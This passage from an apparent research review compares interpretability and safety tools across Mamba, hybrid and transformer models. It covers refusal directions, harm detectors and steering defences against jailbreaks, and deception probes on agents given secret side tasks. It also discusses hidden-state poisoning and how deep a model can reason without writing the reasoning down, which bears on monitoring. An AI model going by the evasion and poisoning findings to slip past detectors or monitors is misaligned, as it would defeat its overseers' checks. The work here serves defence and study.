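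Removing the direction that a probe reads may not remove the information, because the activation can store it redundantly. Suppose an activation stores the same bit y in two places, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the bit perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses, but if it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change. Neither result shows what the model would do without the information.

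Jiang therefore repeated the procedure, removing one direction at a time until no linear probe could beat guessing or a limit was reached, and then removed all those directions from the running model. On parity and a related task about combining permutations, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of the models' advantage over guessing in nine of ten task-model combinations, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

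The tenth combination was Mamba on parity, where the average loss was 46% and the results varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions made the answer unreadable to a linear probe, but the model still solved the task. It may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form.

In versions of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M fine-tuned on parity, removing the whole set eliminated 89% of Mamba's advantage over guessing and 71% of Pythia's. Both models therefore depended on the information, although a probe could often still recover some of it after the removal.

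The layer where a probe works best is also a poor guide to where the model is most vulnerable. In another task, the models had to track how deeply brackets were nested. The table shows the effect of removing a single direction from the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Layer where the probe was best | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 points | 19 | 46.3 points |
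| Pythia-160M | 11 | Smaller than at layer 7 | 7 | 30.2 points |

The probe alone does not show where Mamba computes the nesting depth, although someone relying on it might conclude that this happens in the last layer. Removing a direction does not locate the computation either, since it measures only how sensitive the model is to that change.

The pattern across layers also depends on the task. In the small models, parity was clear in Mamba's activations only at the last layer, while it emerged gradually in the transformer's. For nesting depth, the transformer was already at the ceiling in its first layer, while Mamba built up the answer over several layers. Someone who tested only one of these tasks could easily mistake the result for a general property of the architecture.

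Comparisons between architectures can also go wrong because some Mamba code returns a block's output separately from the residual stream it will join. An experimenter who saves only the stream gets the activations from one block earlier, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. Jiang found that these activations differ from the intended ones by about 31% in the middle of the model and by more than 90% near either end.

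### Heads that look alike

Using a probe to choose components raises a related problem. Jiang and Zhang studied the "state sink" in Mamba-2, where the step size Δ tends to be large at boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. Some heads respond strongly to the opening marker alone. A much larger group, 27–35% of all heads in the two larger models, responds to both the marker and newlines.

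The first version of the work, *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026), concluded that the larger group detects boundaries while the smaller one acts on them. The revision keeps the difference in effects but no longer relies on the similarity in responses. In the larger group, responses to the two kinds of boundary had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. But random heads from the same layers scored 0.82 to 0.86, and heads that respond to three or more kinds of token scored slightly higher than the group, so high similarity is common in these models and is weak evidence of function.

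Disabling the heads gave clearer results. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, disabling the smaller group raised the loss on predicting newlines by 7.4 nats more than disabling random heads. On the same text, disabling the larger group did less harm than disabling random heads, though it did slightly more on another dataset. The model still found a planted item in 40% of trials without the larger group, but in none without the smaller group.

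The smaller group's importance came from something other than the probe's signal. When Jiang and Zhang removed that signal, the input-dependent part of Δ, from those heads, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Δ can still matter elsewhere, since Yarden and colleagues greatly improved retrieval in Mamba-2 by raising it. Jiang and Zhang's result covers only particular heads and boundary tokens, and their intervention left a learned constant part of Δ in place.

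Units chosen by a probe tracked the causal effect more closely in the original Mamba and in Pythia than in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang suspect that this is because all channels of a head share one Δ in Mamba-2. Grouping the original Mamba's channels at random did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so unit size alone doesn't explain it. But the models also differ in other ways, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of the shared Δ.

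Jiang and Zhang recommend that anyone looking for a circuit in such a model run a second probe of a different kind, then separately ablate the heads that only the first probe selected and those that only the second selected. If both sets matter, neither probe has found the whole circuit.

### How representations change with depth

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared six transformers, nine recurrent models and six hybrids across their full depth. They measured how varied the token representations in a text are with the effective rank, which comes from the singular values of the matrix of activations:

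effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 1 if every token has the same representation and 100 if the representations spread evenly over 100 independent directions.

On average, transformers kept 87.3% of their peak diversity at the output, compared with 55.2% for recurrent models and 56.1% for hybrids. Among the recurrent models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet kept more than 92%, while the six Mamba models kept about 41%. Recurrence therefore does not make compression towards the output inevitable, and the compression seems to be a trait of certain trained models. When Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the order of the family averages reversed, and recurrent models ended far more diverse than transformers.

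The recurrent models also changed more steadily from layer to layer, as measured by the ratio of local to overall change, but depth affects this ratio. Among models with 24 layers, the ratio was 0.24 to 0.26 for the five recurrent models, and 0.29 and 0.32 for the two transformers. Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers, had a ratio of 0.19.

The difference most relevant to retrieval came from probes. Hoang and colleagues gave the models a list of 35 keys and values, asked for one value, and trained probes to read from the last token where in the list the answer was. Guessing would give 9.1%. The figures are averages for each family, without the largest transformer:

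| Model family | Best layer | Output layer | Answer in the middle of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Recurrent models | 65.0% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 98.2% |

The last column uses each model's best layer. Diversity does not explain these scores. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet preserved the most diversity of the recurrent models but had the lowest scores at their best layers, about 45%. The clearest comparison is between Mamba-2 and a version with some attention layers, both with 2.7 billion parameters and trained on the same data. Both kept only 10–12% of their peak diversity on this task, but the probe's accuracy at the output was 55.1% for Mamba-2 and 90.8% for the version with attention.

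A recurrent model with a low score may still have the answer, because the probe tests for the answer's position, and a model that looks up a value by its key doesn't need to record where the pair was in the list. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues, for example, Nemotron-H relied more on a key than on a position. Attention may also make positions easier to read because softmax can concentrate on one place, while a recurrent state mixes all the pairs together. Training probes to read the value as well as its position would help distinguish a failure to retrieve from a different way of retrieving.

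## Carrying safety findings from one architecture to another

Developers use probes and steering to make models safer as well as to understand them, and most of the research supporting these methods was done on transformers. Applying that research to a hybrid or an SSM assumes that a finding from a transformer will also hold in the new model because the two are similar. Whether it does depends on which similarities the finding relies on.

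### What the inference assumes

| Finding in a transformer | What the new model must share | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses nearly all harmful requests | Behaviour | Repeat the test |
| It cannot reason at length without writing the reasoning down | Algorithm, here the routes from one step of reasoning to the next | Analyse how information can flow through the layers |
| Certain heads look up the operator's instructions | Components | Ablate or patch the corresponding units |
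| One direction separates harmful from harmless requests | Representation | Test the direction on labelled prompts |

A detector of harmful requests needs only a model that represents harmfulness, but a defence that strengthens refusal also needs a model that refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested both on Codestral-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-2 model for writing code that has had little safety training. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse. It had no effect at low strength and made the text incoherent at higher strength.

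Claims about components are the hardest to carry over, even between transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares standard attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Intervening on the most influential head flipped 43–63% of answers in the standard models but 20% in the grouped ones. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads that were necessary for a task and held information about it that could be read out. Copying their state into a different prompt either did nothing, moved the answer the wrong way or worked no better than a control. If a head's state has no useful effect in another prompt of the same model, there is little reason to expect the head to have a counterpart in another architecture.

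*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests comparing components by their function, their position, when they develop in training, and how they interact with other components. By these criteria, Mamba's short convolution matches a previous-token head in function but not in position. A safety claim that depends only on the function would therefore still hold in Mamba, but a claim about what later layers can read from the residual stream might not.

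### One refusal direction in several architectures

In transformers, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether other architectures have the same direction. They worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B and also used two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B. In each model, they computed the direction like a steering vector, by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, and scaled it to length 1. To carry a direction from one model to another, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a map between the activations. One map was a rotation R, which preserves lengths and angles, and the other was a more flexible linear map W:

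R minimises ‖R·X_source − X_target‖

W minimises ‖W·X_source − X_target‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each column of X holds the activation for one prompt, and λ penalises large weights.

The rotation carried a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba without measurable loss. On prompts with matched wording, the rotated probe had an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained in Falcon-Mamba, while a probe that used only surface features scored 0.54. The rotated probe also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6 and Zamba2. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the scores fell to between 0.33 and 0.52.

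They also held out one category of harm at a time, because perfect scores can hide differences between the probes. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated probe 0.75. Over all eight categories, both averaged 0.95.

The carried direction also affected behaviour. Adding Llama's refusal direction, carried over with the flexible map, to Falcon-Mamba's activations lowered the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 97.0% to 28.5%. Mistral's direction lowered it to 29.5%, but a random direction did not lower it. Evidence that a carried direction controls refusal was weaker in RWKV-6 and in Zamba2's attention layers.

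Bosco and Srinivasan go too far in arguing that a rotation cannot create a match between two models, because a rotation can turn any one direction into any other. A rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could therefore align two models' harm directions even if little else about their activations matched. The control with mismatched prompts doesn't rule this out if it paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, as its low scores suggest. Shuffling the harmful and harmless prompts separately would be a stricter control.

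The rotation worked well only after the researchers rescaled every dimension, so the two spaces are not just rotated copies of each other. Before rescaling, the carried direction's cosine similarity to Falcon-Mamba's own (where 1 means identical) was 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral. After rescaling, it was 0.998. There is good evidence that these models all represent harmfulness in a form that a linear probe can read, and that a transformer's direction can control refusal in Mamba. The evidence that the models share a whole representation space is weaker.

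### Detecting harm with few labels

Carrying a direction over is only worth the trouble if it beats estimating a new one. To test this, Bosco and Srinivasan gave both methods the same small number of labelled prompts and tested them on a category of harm that those prompts did not cover. One method used the prompts to fit the flexible map and carry Llama's direction over. The other used them to estimate a direction in Falcon-Mamba from scratch. The table shows the average AUROC:

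| Labelled prompts | Carried from Llama | Estimated in Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The difference is larger at a realistic threshold. With 64 prompts and false alarms on 5% of harmless requests, the carried direction caught 74.2% of harmful requests and the new one 62.8%, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. At a 1% false alarm rate, the gap was about 8 points. The carried direction did better in seven of the eight categories. Its advantage disappeared when the labelled prompts covered the same kinds of harm as the test.

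The comparison favours the carried direction, because Llama's direction came from many more labelled prompts. A developer who has those prompts could also run them through Falcon-Mamba and reuse the labels, since whether a request is harmful does not depend on which model is given it. In the rotation test, where both models' probes were trained on the same prompts, the carried probe had no advantage. Carrying a direction over should therefore help most when the original data is unavailable, or when the labels depend on the model, as with labels for whether it believes what it is writing.

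### What has to be estimated again

Bosco and Srinivasan got usable refusal directions from the output of a single layer, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Directions estimated in the residual stream itself worked much less well. To separate this from the effect of where the direction is added, they kept the strength constant within each model and varied the two locations. The table shows the success rate of jailbreak attempts, so lower is better:

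| Direction estimated in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6% | 15% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The 100% is misleading because most of those responses were incoherent and the automatic judge counted them as compliance. A direction from the residual stream could work at lower strengths, but only within a narrow range.

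The same rule held in the transformer and the SSM, so the main change between architectures is which component to read. In a transformer it is the attention output, in Falcon-Mamba the output of the state-space block, and in Zamba2 either kind of layer. Probe accuracy alone is not enough to choose the component. A probe could also detect harm from Falcon-Mamba's step size Δ, with an AUROC of 0.95, but in a small test, holding Δ constant barely changed how often the model refused.

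Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence from these parts. A linear detector checks each prompt and, if it finds harm, adds the model's own refusal direction while the model writes its reply. Against one common type of jailbreak, success rates fell in every architecture:

| Model | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama | 25.0% | 0.0% |
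| RWKV-6 | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 31.7% | 5.0% |

These results show that the procedure works in several architectures, but each model used a newly estimated direction. On Falcon-Mamba, returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired worked as well as steering, so the steering itself added no protection.

Several parts of the defence did not transfer to other models. Choosing layers by the criterion that worked for Falcon-Mamba made a second SSM, Falcon3-Mamba, produce degenerate text. The defence lowered the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from 81.5% to 30.0% in Falcon-Mamba but raised it from 63.5% to 78.0% in Mistral.

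The detectors had different weaknesses too. In the transformers and Zamba2, detectors trained on plain prompts flagged every harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak. Adding such requests to the training data fixed this in the transformers and in Zamba2's attention layers. In Zamba2's Mamba layers, the detector still flagged all of them, so the defence behind the 5.0% in the table is unusable in practice. RWKV-6's detector didn't have this problem, but one well-known disguise for harmful requests evaded it completely.

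SSMs also have a weakness that follows from their fixed-size memory. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that input text can overwrite information in a recurrent state, and that attention layers in hybrids only partly compensate for this.

### How much of the toolkit carries over

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that developers can adapt refusal tools to a new architecture without rebuilding them. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) is similarly optimistic about circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering, because most of the SAE features it compared had a match in the other architecture. However, its transformer SAE was larger than its Mamba SAE, which may have inflated the number of matches. The paper also advises caution with features for formatting and document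 boundaries, where SSMs differ more from transformers. This could matter for safety detectors, which often read activations at the end of a user's message.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They point out that researchers developed many of the main techniques specifically for the parts of a transformer. A few, including steering and knowledge editing, have worked in SSMs with varying success. But SSMs raise questions that researchers did not face with transformers, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace an effect from one state update to the next. The survey's strongest doubts concern diffusion models, to which many techniques do not apply directly, partly because these models can fill in several tokens at once.

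The two positions mostly concern different tools. Probes and steering vectors use activations that all these architectures have, so they usually need only new data, layers and thresholds. Methods that trace how information moves between tokens need redesigning, because part of that movement happens inside the recurrent state. For example, patching the residual stream missed the induction record in Mamba.

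### Deception probes and converted models

Probes for deception work in hybrids. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model should know are false, and tested the probes on nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families, which include hybrids. In one test, the models acted as agents with secret instructions to pursue a side task. The best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged more of the steps after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps.

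The group carried over the training texts but trained each probe on the activations of the model it would monitor, so this does not show that a deception probe can move between architectures. Most of the texts came from other models, and their labels hold for any model because each falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same text.

The best type of probe also varied by model. On Kimi K3, probes that combined several layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for linear probes. On the other large models, all types were within 0.05 of each other. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not compare hybrids with matching full-attention models, so the larger gap on Kimi K3 may have nothing to do with linear layers.

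As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested a deception probe before and after a transformer's conversion, or directly measured how much refusal training survives. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its conversion may weaken instruction following and alignment because it trains the new model mainly on pretraining-style text. It calls this a common shortcoming of existing methods for converting models into hybrids, but does not measure the loss. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) compares alignment steps for a converted hybrid, but evaluates them on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality that is weak evidence about refusals.

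### What to re-check in a hybrid

Suppose a developer converts a chat model with 32 softmax layers into a hybrid with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 softmax layers. The safety case for the original relied on refusal tests, a harm detector, a few heads that retrieve the operator's instructions, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

The developer should first repeat the refusal tests on both models to trace any change to the conversion. Some tests should put the operator's instructions far from the harmful request. In the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues studied, following an instruction about which language to use depended mostly on the recurrent state. Following safety instructions may depend on it too. If so, those instructions could fade or be lost in a long conversation even if short tests show no change.

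The harm detector may still work without retraining, since conversion starts from the original model's directions, but its threshold needs checking. Suppose scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores on harmful prompts have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and catches 91% of harmful prompts. If conversion lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but the detector catches only 80%. If it raises every score by 0.5, false alarms increase to 13%. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail this way without producing an error. The test set should include harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, because the problem in Zamba2 appeared on those prompts.

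The claim about the instruction-retrieving heads needs new evidence. Some of those heads no longer exist, and the remaining ones may depend on linear layers to build their queries. Ablation alone could miss that dependence if other layers compensate, so the developer should also patch the linear layers' outputs and recurrent states.

The monitor relies on a limit to how much a model can reason without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that a transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text it writes. They suggest measuring the longest chain of computation that avoids this text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate it for a standard transformer as

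depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × 82, or 2,624 steps.

Each update to the recurrent state uses a matrix that depends on the tokens and not on the state, so a computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results, and so on. For 131,072 tokens this takes 17 rounds, rather than one step per token. In Gated DeltaNet, each round multiplies matrices, which takes about 8 steps if keys have 128 components. The state alone therefore takes about 136 steps per layer, compared with 82 for an entire transformer layer. By this rough count the hybrid is about twice as deep as the original, though a more efficient calculation might lower the figure.

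Sheffield and colleagues describe the increase in depth from DeltaNet layers as moderate, but consider Kimi K3's greater depth somewhat concerning for monitoring. A model that fed its last layer's output back into its first layer 1,000 times would be 1,000 times as deep. The hybrid cannot do this because each state stays within its own layer, so the main reason for monitoring the written reasoning still applies. However, the developer needs to test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour in the converted model, since depth limits only how much reasoning the model could leave out of the text.
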